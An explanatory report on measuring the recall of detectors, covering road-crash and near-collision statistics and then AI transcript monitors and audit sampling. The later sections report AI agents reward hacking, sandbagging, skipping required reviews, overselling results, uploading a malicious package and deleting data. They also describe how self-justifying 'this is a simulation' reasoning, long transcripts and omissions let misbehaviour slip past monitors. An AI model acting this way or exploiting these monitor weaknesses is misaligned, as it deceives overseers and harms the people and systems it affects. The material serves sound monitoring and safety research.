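The software puts N ahead of E, but the people who watched the video found the opposite. Recall was lower for E and false alarms were more common for N, and both errors raised N relative to E. The paper calls the detection reliable, and none of these figures looks alarming.

A breakdown by type of road user would be even more useful, but researchers often publish a single figure. *Evaluating the reliability of automatically generated pedestrian and bicycle crash surrogates* (2023) cites a system for conflicts between bicycles and vehicles with an average accuracy of 87%, which leaves recall unknown. In *AgenticConflictLens* (2026), Khalili, Moshfeghi and colleagues tested a much newer system on 96 hours of video from New York and Bellevue, Washington, which they had to label themselves because public test sets for long recordings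 are scarce. Their main F1 scores, a kind of average of precision and recall, were 0.84 for Bellevue and 0.80 for New York, with all road users pooled.

An F1 of 0.84 is compatible with any recall from 72% to 100%. Even if we knew that overall recall was 84%, recall for a small category could be almost anything. If pedestrians were involved in a fifth of the conflicts, the system could reach 84% by catching only 20% of those conflicts and all of the others. There is some reason to expect recall to differ between categories, because the system first scans for promising stretches of video and scores them partly on how reliably it has tracked the road users. Video of a cyclist who keeps disappearing behind parked cars will tend to score low.

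### Driverless cars compared with human drivers

Comparisons of driverless cars with human drivers rely on crash data with very different miss rates. Since 2021, US rules have required companies to report crashes of automated vehicles, and until June 2025 that included almost any physical contact. Human drivers often don't report a dented bumper, or even an injury. The federal road safety agency, NHTSA, estimates that the police don't hear about 32% of injury crashes.

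Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, therefore in effect divides the police-reported rate of human injury crashes by 0.68 to allow for the missing 32%. Over 271 million miles to June 2026, its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the adjusted human benchmark of 3.77. Without the adjustment, the benchmark would be about 2.56 and the reduction 74%.

The adjustment multiplies the ratio of Waymo's rate to the human rate by 0.68. This makes little difference when the ratio is already small, but a large difference when it is near 1. The last column below shows the ratios without the adjustment, assuming that Waymo applied it evenly to all types of crash.

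| Injury crashes | Waymo | Adjusted human benchmark | Reduction | Reduction without adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With pedestrians | 7 | 93 | 93% | 89% |
| With cyclists | 9 | 65 | 86% | 80% |
| Rear-end, between vehicles | 88 | 169 | 48% | 23% |

Half of the claimed advantage in rear-end crashes thus depends on one national estimate. Waymo acknowledges that this estimate has no straightforward confidence interval and that under-reporting may vary by city.

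Underreporting may also differ between road users. *Injury and fatality risks for child pedestrians and cyclists on public roads* reports that NHTSA's police-based data understate non-fatal injuries by about 16% for pedestrians and 37% for cyclists. With these figures in place of the 32%, Waymo's reductions would be about 91% for pedestrians and 87% for cyclists, close to the published figures. The uneven miss rate in the benchmark has little effect here because the difference between Waymo and the benchmark is so large.

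Waymo does not adjust for underreporting of airbag deployments or serious injuries. It says no estimate exists for unreported airbag crashes, though it thinks human data are probably less complete there too. Without an adjustment, the reductions are 82% for airbag deployments and 95% for serious injuries, so the case that its cars crash less does not depend on adjusting the data.

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, call it reasonable to add estimated unreported crashes to the human drivers' count, but object that this assumes the crashes people don't report to the police resemble the minor ones that companies must report. They instead removed minor crashes from the automated vehicles' count. They read the companies' descriptions of 736 incidents and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each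 one to the police, disregarding the expensive sensors and the company name on the car. They answered yes or maybe for 22%. On that basis, Waymo's driverless cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% lower than the human drivers' rate of 4.06.

This method needs no estimate of what human drivers conceal, but it depends heavily on the judgement of three readers. The 68% reduction is based on 64 Waymo crashes, 25 marked "yes" and 39 marked "maybe". Teoh and colleagues included the "maybe" cases to be cautious; counting only the "yes" cases would give a reduction of about 88%. Counting all 372 of Waymo's driverless incidents in the sample, however slight, would make Waymo's rate more than 80% higher than the human one. That last comparison is unfair because it sets scraped bumpers against police reports, but it shows how much the result depends on which incidents are excluded.

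The filter also removes a much larger share of some types of crash than of others. The readers judged 72% of side-on collisions reportable but only 15% of incidents in which a pedestrian and a vehicle touched, partly because companies had to report even trivial contact with pedestrians. This left Waymo's driverless cars with one pedestrian crash and three cyclist crashes. The cyclist rate was 19% above that of human drivers, but the confidence interval runs from 62% below to 269% above. Waymo's own cyclist comparison covers five times the mileage and is more informative, even with its adjustment removed.

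A third approach is to compare automated cars with a different group of human drivers. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) used ride-hail drivers in San Francisco. Automated cars with a safety driver on board crashed about as often as the ride-hail drivers, though their crash rate was lower than two earlier estimates for human drivers. Waymo's driverless cars had a lower crash rate than the ride-hail drivers.

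Comparing how common different types of crash are doesn't require mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) used a language model to sort companies' crash descriptions into the categories of a federal survey of police-reported crashes. The share of crashes in which a vehicle turned across another's path was 0.23 to 0.46 times as large for driverless cars as for human drivers, depending on which crashes counted as reportable. Jang could not measure the model's recall for this category, but calculated that missed crashes alone could explain the difference only if the model missed more than half of them, assuming it never applied the label wrongly. A rougher check, which counted every crash involving a left turn or U-turn as this type, also found a smaller share for driverless cars, but not after Jang reweighted the human data to match the conditions in which automated vehicles drive.

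The model was much worse at identifying who hit whom. The recorded points of contact showed that the automated vehicle had struck the other party in 26 crashes, but the model identified only 7 of these. Jang thinks its labels reflected the framing of the descriptions, which the operators write. Using those labels would have cut the share of crashes in which the automated vehicle struck the other party from 10.7% to 4.1%, so he used the recorded contact points instead.

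### When one blind spot causes both errors

Nothing suggests that the cars in those 19 crashes failed to detect anyone. The error entered the statistic later, when a language model processed the reports. A car can also hit a pedestrian its software failed to detect, and the crash still enters the statistics because the pedestrian, a witness or the police reports it. So the high miss rate for children in detector tests doesn't imply that driverless cars hit more children or that crash statistics leave children out.

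When a company counts near-collisions from its cars' own logs, the same detection failure can cause a near-collision and keep it out of the count. If the software never detects a pedestrian who jumps out of the way, the car doesn't brake and the log contains no near-collision. The count then omits some of the most dangerous events, so a worse detector can produce a better safety record. Injury crashes are less likely to be missed, because an injured person can complain. Very light contact is more likely to be missed, since Waymo describes its reporting as covering known crashes that its sensors detect.

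A separate roadside camera helps only if it fails in different situations from the car's sensors. If darkness or a parked van hides a cyclist from both, the camera will tend to miss the events in which the car was most dangerous. The same dependence can bias capture-recapture, which estimates missed events from the overlap between two sources. Hospital records have different weaknesses from cameras, but they include only people who were hurt. To find missed near-collisions, someone has to watch a sample of the video that the software did not flag, preferably filmed from an angle that the car did not have.

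## Which kinds of AI misbehaviour transcript monitors miss

A transcript monitor usually has the evidence of misbehaviour in the text it reads, but it still overlooks some of it. Its recall varies with the kind of misbehaviour because it depends on what the monitor is instructed to look for, how plainly the misbehaviour shows, and sometimes what the agent wrote about its own conduct.

### Miss rates in three categories

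*AutoMonitor-Bench* tested 22 language models as monitors on 3,010 samples, arranged in 1,505 pairs of one harmless response to a task and one that misbehaves. The pairs cover three categories: safety and permission violations (1,172 samples), which include help with harmful requests and insecure code; sycophancy and bias (962), where the misbehaving response follows a misleading hint; and specification gaming (876), where it exploits a loophole to look successful.

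The monitors missed safety violations least often and sycophancy and bias most often. Specification gaming was in between, though results varied widely by model. Across all categories, miss rates ranged from below 10% to about 70%, depending on the model. All of the models date from 2025 or earlier, so monitors built on current models probably miss less. The order of the categories may change less than the rates.

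This order is probably because safety violations, such as insecure code or harmful instructions, appear in one place in a transcript, while sycophancy is harder to locate. To create sycophancy, the developers took questions with known answers, added a hint such as "I am certain that the answer is D", and counted a response as misbehaviour if it ended on the wrong answer in the hint. The hint can influence a whole page of reasoning in which no single step looks dishonest.

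Each monitor ran under two sets of instructions, one that asked only for a verdict and one that also asked for a quotation as evidence. Requiring evidence noticeably lowered the miss rate for safety violations but also caused many more false alarms. It lowered the miss rate for sycophancy and bias only slightly, so recall became more uneven. The uneven recall and the false alarms would both inflate the raw count of safety violations relative to sycophancy.

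The order of the categories is less certain than it looks because of how the developers chose the samples. They kept a specification gaming response only if two experts agreed that it was gaming and a clearly honest response to the same task was available. This makes the labels reliable but excludes ambiguous cases, which a monitor would probably miss most often. For sycophancy, some of the apparent misses may be honest mistakes by the model that gave the answer. A model that gets a four-option question wrong will pick the hinted wrong answer about one time in three by chance, and the test counts this as sycophancy. The developers had expected specification gaming to be the hardest category to detect, and that may still be true in real use.

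### Faults with no category

A monitor can also detect a fault but leave it out of the count because its rubric doesn't cover it. The quality check that Zhang and colleagues studied rated each conversation with a food-ordering agent on three scales: whether the agent understood the customer's intent, whether it kept to the brand's tone of voice, and whether it personalised its answers. Human reviewers confirmed 30 recurring problems, half of which fell outside all three scales.

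| Kind of problem | Confirmed problems | Scale in the rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping track of the cart and the conversation | 8 | none |
| Safeguards, such as confirmation before an order | 3 | none |
| Recovery after a misunderstanding | 2 | none |
| Safety, such as allergens | 2 | none |
| Knowledge and use of tools | 8 | partly, under intent |
| Tone of voice | 7 | brand voice |

The model behind the check did note many of these faults. In a set of 220 conversations, it reported a suspected bug in 125. Of those reports, 114 described a problem with the cart or the confirmation step, and the model filed 113 of the 114 under "brand voice".

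A ranking of the agent's problems based on the check's own log would have put brand voice first. Brand voice accounts for 43 of the log's 74 entries (58%), but only 7 of the 30 problems that reviewers confirmed (23%). The comparison is rough because the log and the reviewers count in different units, but the gap is large.

The pass-or-fail result that decides whether a new version can ship was even less informative. It ignores the ratings, and a conversation fails only if the agent crashes, gives no answer or fails a fixed check. As a result, none of the 100 conversations in the batch with 23 confirmed defects failed. In an earlier set of 381 conversations, 121 failed, all because the agent returned no response. A chart of failures would have shown a large improvement between the earlier set and the later ones, even though it measured only outages.

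These are small samples from one company's product. The 95% confidence interval for recall is 6% to 55% for the batch in which the check caught 2 of 9 problems, and 0% to 14% where it caught 0 of 23. Zhang and colleagues also sorted the notes by keyword, and a note is not a confirmed defect. The sample size hardly matters for the pass-or-fail result, though, because a check that never reads the ratings will miss these defects however many conversations it processes.

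*Alignment Risk Update* (2026), Anthropic's April risk report on its model Claude Mythos Preview, gives a smaller example. Anthropic took part of the monitor it uses during training and tested it on a set of reward hacks, which are tricks that earn a model a high score without doing the task properly. The monitor detected about 90% of them often enough that Anthropic would have rated them a severe issue. The exceptions included an attempted hack that the monitor noticed but classed as inefficient tool use, and a hack that the model's instructions had described as permissible.

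Training a monitor on a category it misses can reduce those misses but increase them in another category. *AutoMonitor-Bench* reports this result for a small open model, Qwen3-4B. Training on insecure code cut the miss rate for insecure code from 0.59 to 0.00, with false alarms on only 3% of harmless samples, but the miss rate for specification gaming in code rose to 0.86. If the two kinds of misbehaviour were equally common, this monitor would report about seven cases of insecure code for every case of gaming.

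Broader training did not solve the problem either. After training on all 153,581 examples, the monitor missed 70% of specification gaming, compared with 49% before any training. Training on sycophancy lowered miss rates in almost every category, but the monitor then flagged 64% to 93% of harmless responses. A larger model might have less of this problem, but a good result in the category a company has just worked on is no evidence about the others.

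### Evidence spread over many turns

A monitor can detect some faults only by comparing one turn of a conversation with another. In one of the test conversations with the ordering agent, the customer asked what was in the cart, then mentioned a dairy allergy and told the agent to confirm the order anyway. A monitor that rates the last reply for tone will find nothing wrong. To catch the problem, it has to compare the allergy with the items added to the cart earlier.

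Zhang and colleagues judge that the check's recall falls as the necessary context grows. Without measuring it, they rate recall as "medium" for faults that a single turn reveals, such as an invented statistic or a reply in the wrong language, and close to none for a mix-up about which earlier offer the customer was accepting. The 114 notes fit poorly with these ratings, because the model wrote about cart and confirmation faults in more than half of the 220 conversations, even though those faults depend on several turns. We can't tell what share of the defects it noticed without matching the notes to confirmed defects, but for this agent the missing categories and the disconnected result probably did more damage than the spread of the evidence across turns.

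A monitor has several chances to catch misbehaviour that recurs within a conversation. This helps explain why one of Anthropic's monitors scored 96% on one artificial test set and 72% on another. The first figure is the share of whole conversations in which the monitor flagged at least one passage, and the second is the share of single passages it flagged. If misses were independent, a monitor that catches 72% of passages would catch more than 99% of conversations containing four of them. Misses probably aren't independent, because whatever hides one passage from the monitor can hide the others in the same conversation. Still, a category made up of single acts will tend to have lower recall than one made up of repeated acts, even if each passage is equally easy to judge.

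The monitor also sometimes missed single passages in which the agent considered a harmful action in its reasoning and then rejected it, even when Anthropic thought the signal was clear enough to flag. Whether a rejected idea should count as an incident depends on the purpose of the statistic.

### Omissions and deliberate underperformance

The Transluce researchers found omissions harder to catch than active lies in their coding sessions. They reported that larger models could catch omissions, such as when an agent called its changes ready to merge without ever having launched the required review. But because omissions were hard to catch, the researchers decided not to measure behaviours such as laziness, so the results leave them out. A reader who sees only the two published rates (1.9% of sessions for severe monitor evasion and 1.8% for severe overselling of results) could easily assume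 that they cover all the misbehaviour.

An omission can also be identified only if the agent was expected to act. A skipped review counts as monitor evasion only if a rule required the review, and many of the sessions contained no such rule. One user accounted for almost half of the severe cases of monitor evasion, possibly because that user's sessions included explicit rules about code review. Agents that work for less careful users may skip just as many reviews without breaking any rule in the transcript. This is a problem of definition rather than recall, but it distorts comparisons in the same way, because a team that writes more rules will appear to have worse agents.

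The extreme case is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does a task worse than it could. Anthropic's best guess in April was that its monitors flag a high share of individual transcripts for most kinds of misalignment-related risk from a coding agent, "with the exception of strategic sandbagging". A sandbagged transcript may contain nothing but mediocre work, which is common. In an earlier exercise, an automated audit identified the odd behaviour that researchers had planted in 7 of 10 models. One of its three failures was a passive kind of sandbagging on research, which looks much like ordinary weakness. The audit could question the models, whereas a transcript monitor can only read what they wrote.

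Similarly, the training monitor did not reliably detect some reward hacks in which a model completed only the part of the task that counted toward its score. In such cases, everything the model did may be correct, and the fault is in what it left out.

A count of zero for sandbagging is weak evidence that none occurred. Correcting for recall doesn't help, because zero divided by any nonzero recall is still zero. Detecting sandbagging requires comparing the work with what the same model achieves elsewhere, which takes more than one transcript.

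### Test sets and long transcripts

The April report gives positive rates (the share of a test set that the monitor flagged) for two versions of Anthropic's main monitor. The newer version writes out its reasoning before it decides. SHADE-Arena and Minimal-LinuxBench are tests in which an agent pursues a secret side task, and MonitorBench is a set of transcripts for testing monitors.

| Test set | Older version | Newer version |
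|---|---|---|
| Artificial transcripts of dangerous or scheming behaviour | 92% | 100% |
| Transcripts that staff produced in an attack exercise | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Real internal transcripts with reckless or risky behaviour | 6 of 7 | 5 of 7 |
| SHADE-Arena, agent reasons at length | 94% | 97% |
| Minimal-LinuxBench, side task succeeded (69 transcripts) | 70% | 93% |
| MonitorBench, hard cases (20 transcripts) | 90% | 87% |
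| The same, with 200,000 harmless tokens added | 68% | 63% |
| The same, with 400,000 harmless tokens added | 5% | 32% |

The newer version did better on most of the artificial tests and slightly worse on the real transcripts, which most resemble what the monitor is meant to catch. There were only seven real transcripts, and the 95% confidence interval around 5 of 7 is about 36% to 92%, so the difference between the versions is not meaningful and even the gap from 100% is only suggestive. Still, the results show why a company shouldn't estimate its monitor's recall from artificial transcripts alone, since the choice of test set can matter far more than the version of the monitor. Both versions flagged close to 0% against the best attack that an outside tester devised, though Anthropic thinks its model would be unlikely to exploit such weaknesses without detailed information about them.

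The last two rows show the effect of length. A token is a word or part of a word, so 200,000 tokens are roughly the length of a very long novel. With 200,000 tokens of harmless material, the newer version's miss rate on the hard cases rose from 13% to 37%, and with 400,000 it rose to 68%. Anthropic regards the 400,000-token test as less like its real set-up, where the monitor runs many times on a single transcript. The figures also come from only 20 transcripts, which the monitor judged three times each.

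Longer transcripts seem to reduce detection most when the misbehaviour is already hard to spot. The newer version still flagged 87% of Anthropic's internal test cases with the same 200,000 tokens added, and the detection rate didn't fall when the company added 400,000.

Transcript length affects category counts because some kinds of misbehaviour occur mostly in long tasks. An agent that disables a test halfway through a day's work on a large program leaves a far longer transcript than one that flatters a user in a short chat. Even if the two acts were equally easy to recognise in isolation, the monitor would probably miss more of the first kind. Recall measured on short test transcripts would then overstate the monitor's actual recall, by different amounts for different categories.

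Longer transcripts may also cause more false alarms. In *Paranoid Monitors*, Yang, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) lengthened transcripts of an agent making bank transfers. Beyond 30,000 tokens, standard monitors gave harmless transcripts higher suspicion scores than malicious ones. The result comes from a single task, and Anthropic's monitors evidently work on much longer transcripts. But if the effect is common, the flag rate on long transcripts could rise while recall falls.

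### Reasoning that persuades the monitor

Monitors often read an agent's written reasoning as well as its actions, because a model that intends harm may write down its plan. In September 2026, Anthropic reported a case in which reading the reasoning made the monitor worse. Claude models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a misconfigured environment gave them access. Anthropic later ran its monitors on transcripts of three of the incidents.

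The offline monitor reads transcripts after the agent has acted, while auto mode, a feature of Anthropic's coding product, checks each action before the agent carries it out.

| Model in the incident | Offline monitor | Actions that auto mode would have blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | would probably have missed it | 66% |
| Internal research model | would have caught it | 7% |
| Opus 4.7 | would have caught it | 55% |

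Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository from which most Python software is installed, and 15 systems installed it. In its reasoning the model repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it was not. The monitor accepted this and flagged only about 1% of its actions. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and showed the monitor only the instructions, the actions and their results, it flagged about 50%. An earlier version of the monitor flagged 1% of ordinary internal traffic in April, so the attack apparently looked no more suspicious than a normal day's work. (The April figure does not count single actions, so the comparison is loose.)

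In the internal research model's incident, by contrast, the monitor caught the harm because the model's reasoning described it. None of the instructions, actions or results triggered a flag. A monitor that never saw the agents' reasoning would therefore have been more likely to catch the Mythos 5 incident but would probably have missed this one. Running the monitor both with and without the reasoning might catch all three incidents, but it would raise more false alarms.

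Auto mode missed misbehaviour for a different reason. Anthropic thinks it would have blocked so few of the research model's actions because they looked like an ordinary exercise, and auto mode's instructions said not to block intended exercise activities. A third kind of monitor, designed to stop any offensive cyber work, flagged more than 40% of the turns in every transcript. Its results don't depend on whether the activity is real or authorised, so an agent has fewer ways to mislead it. For the same reason, it flags legitimate exercises, and Anthropic leaves it switched off in these tests.

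Persuasion of this kind can distort statistics about the reasoning itself. Anthropic used a classifier model to find training episodes in which Mythos 5 argued its way past a constraint, and sorted them by the form of the argument. "The tests won't check this" made up 42% of the flagged episodes, and "this isn't real" only 0.5%. If the second argument misleads the classifier more often than the first, its true share is above 0.5%. The effect may be small here, because the classifier was looking for self-serving arguments, whereas the offline monitor was looking for harm.

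After the incidents, Anthropic added a monitor with instructions aimed at this kind of behaviour. That should raise recall for similar events, which will make them look more common even if the agents act no differently.

### Do monitors miss severe incidents more often?

In road data, recall usually rises with severity. Readers of AI safety statistics may assume the same is true of AI monitors, so that a monitor that misses minor lapses will at least catch serious ones.

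Some evidence suggests that monitors miss severe misbehaviour less often. The monitors in *AutoMonitor-Bench* missed explicit safety violations least often. Anthropic's offline monitor is meant mainly to catch catastrophic sabotage, and in April the company reported that its pipeline had surfaced several of the most important dangerous actions that Mythos Preview took. But the benchmark's safety violations are easy to catch because they are explicit, and explicit violations are not necessarily severe. Anthropic could also judge its pipeline only against dangerous actions that people already knew about.

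In the September assessment, by contrast, the monitor would have missed the one incident of the three that worried Anthropic most. This is weak evidence, because a monitor that missed one of the three at random would miss the worst one a third of the time. Which incident is worst also depends on the measure. Anthropic ranks them by how misaligned the model's behaviour was, but the Opus 4.7 incident, which the monitor would have caught, involved bulk downloading a real company's user data and deleting records.

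A plausible reason for such misses is that models tend to argue that their situation is fake before they do severe harm, and the same argument persuaded the offline monitor. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of 150 runs, and in all of those harmful runs its reasoning described either the whole environment or the people it was dealing with as fake. Two newer models did severe harm in about a third of runs, and only while saying, correctly in this case, that the environment was simulated. A model that believes its situation is real and holds back produces neither the harm nor the text that misleads the monitor.

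Monitoring can also miss accidents. Mythos Preview twice deleted large numbers of computing jobs by mistake. The first-stage monitor flagged both incidents, but a later filter, which focuses on high-risk misconduct, probably dropped them. Staff discovered a separate case only because the jobs were gone. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs but can't confirm this without a monitoring record. Severe misbehaviour that leaves no visible damage, such as introducing a subtle flaw into a safety experiment, would give staff no such clue.

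The ordering agent also shows that serious faults can go undetected. In the largest batch, reviewers confirmed 85 defects. Most were of high severity, and many involved money or broken safeguards, but the pass-or-fail result again failed to reveal those that formed recurring patterns. The check had no scale for safety, so it was less likely to label an ignored allergy correctly than a slip in tone.

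On this evidence, severity alone does not predict recall. Monitors do well on severe acts that are explicit and resemble what their instructions describe, but badly on those that look like accidents, permitted work or part of a simulation. Estimating the number of severe incidents therefore requires measuring recall for them separately, since recall for incidents in general may differ.

Grading can also lower the count of severe cases more than the count of mild ones. Under the Transluce rubrics, the judge had to treat anything unknown as not severe, and only severe verdicts then had to hold up against a second model's objections. This makes the severe cases more credible, but the reported ratio of severe to mild cases is probably too low.

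## Measuring the miss rate of each category with an audit sample

In an audit, reviewers read a random sample of the unflagged records as well as the flags, and scale up what they find.

### The procedure

1. Decide what counts as one record and which categories to measure. A record can be a whole transcript, a single action by an agent or a minute of video, as long as the monitor and the reviewers use the same unit. Include a category called "other". Half of the confirmed problems with the food-ordering agent had no place in the monitor's rubric, and an audit that copied the rubric would miss them again.
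2. Split the records into flagged and unflagged.
3. Draw records at random from both piles and write down the rate for each. Reviewers might read every flagged record and one in 300 of the rest.
4. Mix the two samples, hide the flags, and have reviewers check every record for every category. A transcript that the monitor flagged for a false claim may also contain a disabled check that it overlooked.
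5. Weight each record by the inverse of its chance of selection. If reviewers read one record in 300, each of those records counts as 300.
6. For each category, calculate recall from the weighted numbers of caught and missed incidents, with a confidence interval.

Hand-picked transcripts can't be used to measure a miss rate, because nobody knows how many other transcripts each one represents. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) suggests deliberately choosing some transcripts to read, such as those that barely passed a test or finished suspiciously fast. This is a good way to discover new kinds of failure. An auditor who wants to include such transcripts in the sample can put each kind in a separate pile and draw from it at random.

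Step 4 hides the flags because a reviewer who knows that the monitor passed a transcript may expect to find nothing in it. Reviewers may also read flagged transcripts closely and skim the others. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* warns that using a better reference test for positive results than for negative ones makes both recall and specificity look too high. Its example is a study of lung scans for blood clots, in which only 57 of the 131 patients with normal or nearly normal scans had the standard test. For the other 74, the researchers relied on the absence of other evidence of a clot.

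A blind review can still be too small. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) checked three model judges that look for specific kinds of overreach by AI agents. For each judge, an annotator read four transcripts that the judge had flagged, three that it had not and three borderline ones, without seeing the verdicts or the name of the agent's model. The researchers weighted the results correctly, but three clear negatives per judge give very little information about recall. If 30% of clear negatives contained a missed incident, a sample of three would contain none about a third of the time.

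In that study, the annotator and a judge disagreed about whether some file edits counted, and the researchers concluded that the annotator had misread the rubric. They may well be right, but rechecking just the disagreements can only make the monitor look better, so a fair recheck would also include some agreements.

Weighting an audit sample magnifies the effect of disagreements over definitions. *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026) audited a detector for "quiet replacements", in which a model receives a wrong value from a tool and later uses the right one without mentioning the error or running the tool again. Two annotators, who could not see the flags, each judged 30 of the 1,020 flagged events and 30 of the 2,148 unflagged ones, so each one in the unflagged sample represented about 72 unflagged events. One annotator found 10 misses, but in 8 of them the model had run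 the same call again, which the definition excludes. Dropping those 8 lowers the estimated number of misses from roughly 700 to 140 and puts the detector's recall at 83% by that annotator's labels. A short trial round, in which annotators label the same few records and compare their answers, would probably have caught the problem early.

### A worked example

Suppose a company has 1,000,000 transcripts and its monitor flags 2,000. Reviewers read all the flagged transcripts and confirm 1,500 as incidents. They also read a random 3,000 of the 998,000 unflagged transcripts and find 3 incidents.

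Each unflagged transcript in the sample stands for 998,000 / 3,000, or about 333. The 3 misses therefore stand for about 998, and

recall = 1,500 / (1,500 + 998) = 60%

Without the weights, it would seem that the monitor had caught 1,500 of 1,503 incidents, or 99.8%.

The 1,500 caught incidents are a complete count, so nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 3 misses found in the sample. The exact 95% interval for a count of 3 puts the average number of misses in samples of this size between 0.62 and 8.8. Multiplying by 333 gives between about 200 and 2,900 missed incidents, which puts recall between 34% and 88%. At 50 transcripts a week, reviewers would need more than a year to read the unflagged sample alone.

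The estimates are even less certain for single categories. Here is one way in which the same incidents might divide.

| | Confirmed flags | Misses in sample | Estimated misses | Recall | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disabled checks | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 100% | at least 50% |
| False claims of success | 400 | 2 | 665 | 38% | 14% to 83% |
| Other | 100 | 1 | 333 | 23% | 5% to 92% |
| All | 1,500 | 3 | 998 | 60% | 34% to 88% |

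The audit has not shown that recall differs between categories, although it appears to differ a lot. If recall were 60% in every category, reviewers would still find no disabled checks that the monitor had missed in about one audit sample out of seven.

The intervals also assume that misses occur independently. Misses may instead cluster, which makes the true uncertainty larger. In the Transluce study, for example, one user accounted for almost half of the severe monitor evasion. An auditor can allow for this by treating all of a user's transcripts as one unit when calculating the interval.

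### What zero misses would prove

If the 3,000 unflagged transcripts had contained no incidents, estimated recall would be 100%, but the company could only conclude with 95% confidence that recall was at least 60%. When a sample of n unflagged records contains no misses, the 95% upper bound on the share of all unflagged records that are misses is about 3/n. Here that is 0.1%, or nearly 1,000 of the 998,000 unflagged transcripts. To show that recall was at least 90%, reviewers would have to read about 18,000 unflagged transcripts without finding a miss.

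Medical researchers know the problem from screening tests. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives a hypothetical example with 500 patients. A scan looks abnormal in 100 of them. Of these, 75 have a biopsy, and 50 of the biopsies find cancer. Of the 400 patients with normal scans, only 40 have a biopsy, and 5 of the biopsies find cancer. Among the patients who had a biopsy, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. Weighting these patients to represent all 500 lowers the scan's estimated recall to 57%, because each biopsied patient with a normal scan stands for ten patients.

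| Cancers found in the 40 biopsies after normal scans | Weighted recall |
|---|---|
| 5 | 57% |
| 4 | 63% |
| 3 | 69% |
| 2 | 77% |
| 1 | 87% |
| 0 | 100% |

One patient can change the weighted recall by more than ten percentage points. Cronin and Vickers found a published study of a cervical cancer test that reported a weighted recall of 100%. The study had found no misses, and a single one would have reduced the figure to 70%. The estimate from a study of heart scans with 32 misses was much more stable. It was 65%, and would have been 68% with 25 misses or 62% with 40.

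The weights are also less trustworthy in medicine than in a well-run audit. *Statistical methods for evaluating the fine needle aspiration cytology procedure* sets out the standard correction, which assumes that unverified patients resemble verified ones with the same test result and the same recorded information. Doctors may break this assumption by ordering biopsies for patients who worry them for unrecorded reasons, whereas a well-run audit satisfies it by drawing its sample at random.

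*TensorBound* (2026) includes a real audit of this kind, though of software bug reports. An initial filter let 780 records through, and reviewers confirmed 264 of them as the type of bug the researchers wanted. To estimate what the filter had missed, they checked 600 of the roughly 6,700 discarded records and found 4 such bugs. That rate implies about 45 missed bugs among all the discarded records, so the filter's recall was about 85%. The method used above gives an interval of roughly 70% to 96%. It is narrower than in the company example because the estimated misses are few compared with the 264 bugs that got through. The estimate covers only bugs in the records the researchers had collected, just as an audit of monitored transcripts does not cover agents that run outside the monitoring.

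### An audit of four categories

The clearest example for transcript monitors is *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026), a study by a team that includes researchers at the UK AI Security Institute. The team built monitors, which they call scanners, for four kinds of flaw in tests for AI agents: the agent may have access to the answer, the required answer format may be unclear, the answer may be easy to guess, or the agent's tools may fail. Measuring recall for these faults in the test poses the same problem as measuring it for misbehaviour by the agent.

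The researchers divided the transcripts by benchmark and by whether a scanner had flagged them, and aimed to review 25 flagged and 25 unflagged transcripts from each benchmark. Reviewers graded each transcript from 0 to 3, and a grade of 2 or more counted as a violation. The researchers then weighted each result by the inverse of the transcript's chance of selection. For the scanner that used OpenAI's GPT-5.4, they found the following.

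| Flaw | Violations that reviewers found | Caught by the scanner | Unweighted recall | Weighted recall | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the answer | 62 | 52 | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.58 to 0.84 |
| Unclear answer format | 20 | 14 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.13 to 0.51 |
| Guessable answer | 19 | 18 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.80 to 1.00 |
| Tool failure | 10 | 9 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.42 to 1.00 |

Weighting matters most for unclear answer formats. The scanner caught 14 of the 20 violations in the sample, but its estimated recall is only 25%. The 6 misses came from large groups of unflagged transcripts. Reviewers had read only a small part of these groups, so each miss must represent about seven transcripts or more on average. Without weighting, the scanner's recall for unclear formats would appear to be 70%, level with its true recall for access to the answer.

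The intervals for guessable answers and unclear formats do not overlap, so recall seems to differ between these categories. If we ignore false alarms, the scanner's counts would overstate the ratio of guessable answers to unclear formats by a factor of almost four. The figure for tool failures is much less reliable because it depends on a single miss.

With the same instructions, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced a different pattern, with recall between 0.42 and 0.45 for the first three flaws and 0.17 for tool failures. A company that changes the model behind its monitor therefore needs a new audit, even if it keeps the same instructions. Results also varied widely between benchmarks, although the sample for each benchmark was small.

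The study's main weakness is that its test-set reviewers could see the scanners' output. If a scanner's explanation persuaded them that a flawed transcript was fine, they would have overlooked a miss, and the recall figures would be too high. But the output may also have helped them, because some flaws were difficult or impossible to spot unaided, and one scanner's comments could reveal what the other had missed.

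People labelled the development set without the scanners' help, so comparing it with the test set gives a rough check on whether reviewers deferred to the scanners. For access to the answer, the GPT-5.4 scanner's recall was 0.53 on the development set and 0.70 on the test set, as we would expect if reviewers had deferred to it. But the Sonnet scanner's recall fell from 0.47 to 0.42. The two sets also drew on partly different benchmarks, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the lack of blinding mattered.

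### How many records to read

The cheapest thing to establish is that incidents are not very common. If reviewers catch a share r of the incidents they read, the number of transcripts they must read without finding any, in order to rule out a prevalence of p with 95% confidence, is

n = log(0.05) / log(1 − p × r)

If human reviewers catch 80% of violations, as Mohl and colleagues assume, they have to read about 75 transcripts and find no violations to rule out a violation rate of 5% or more. A scanner with 50% recall needs about 120 transcripts, provided that people check its flags. Estimating the violation rate to within five percentage points, when it is below 10%, takes about 200 transcripts.

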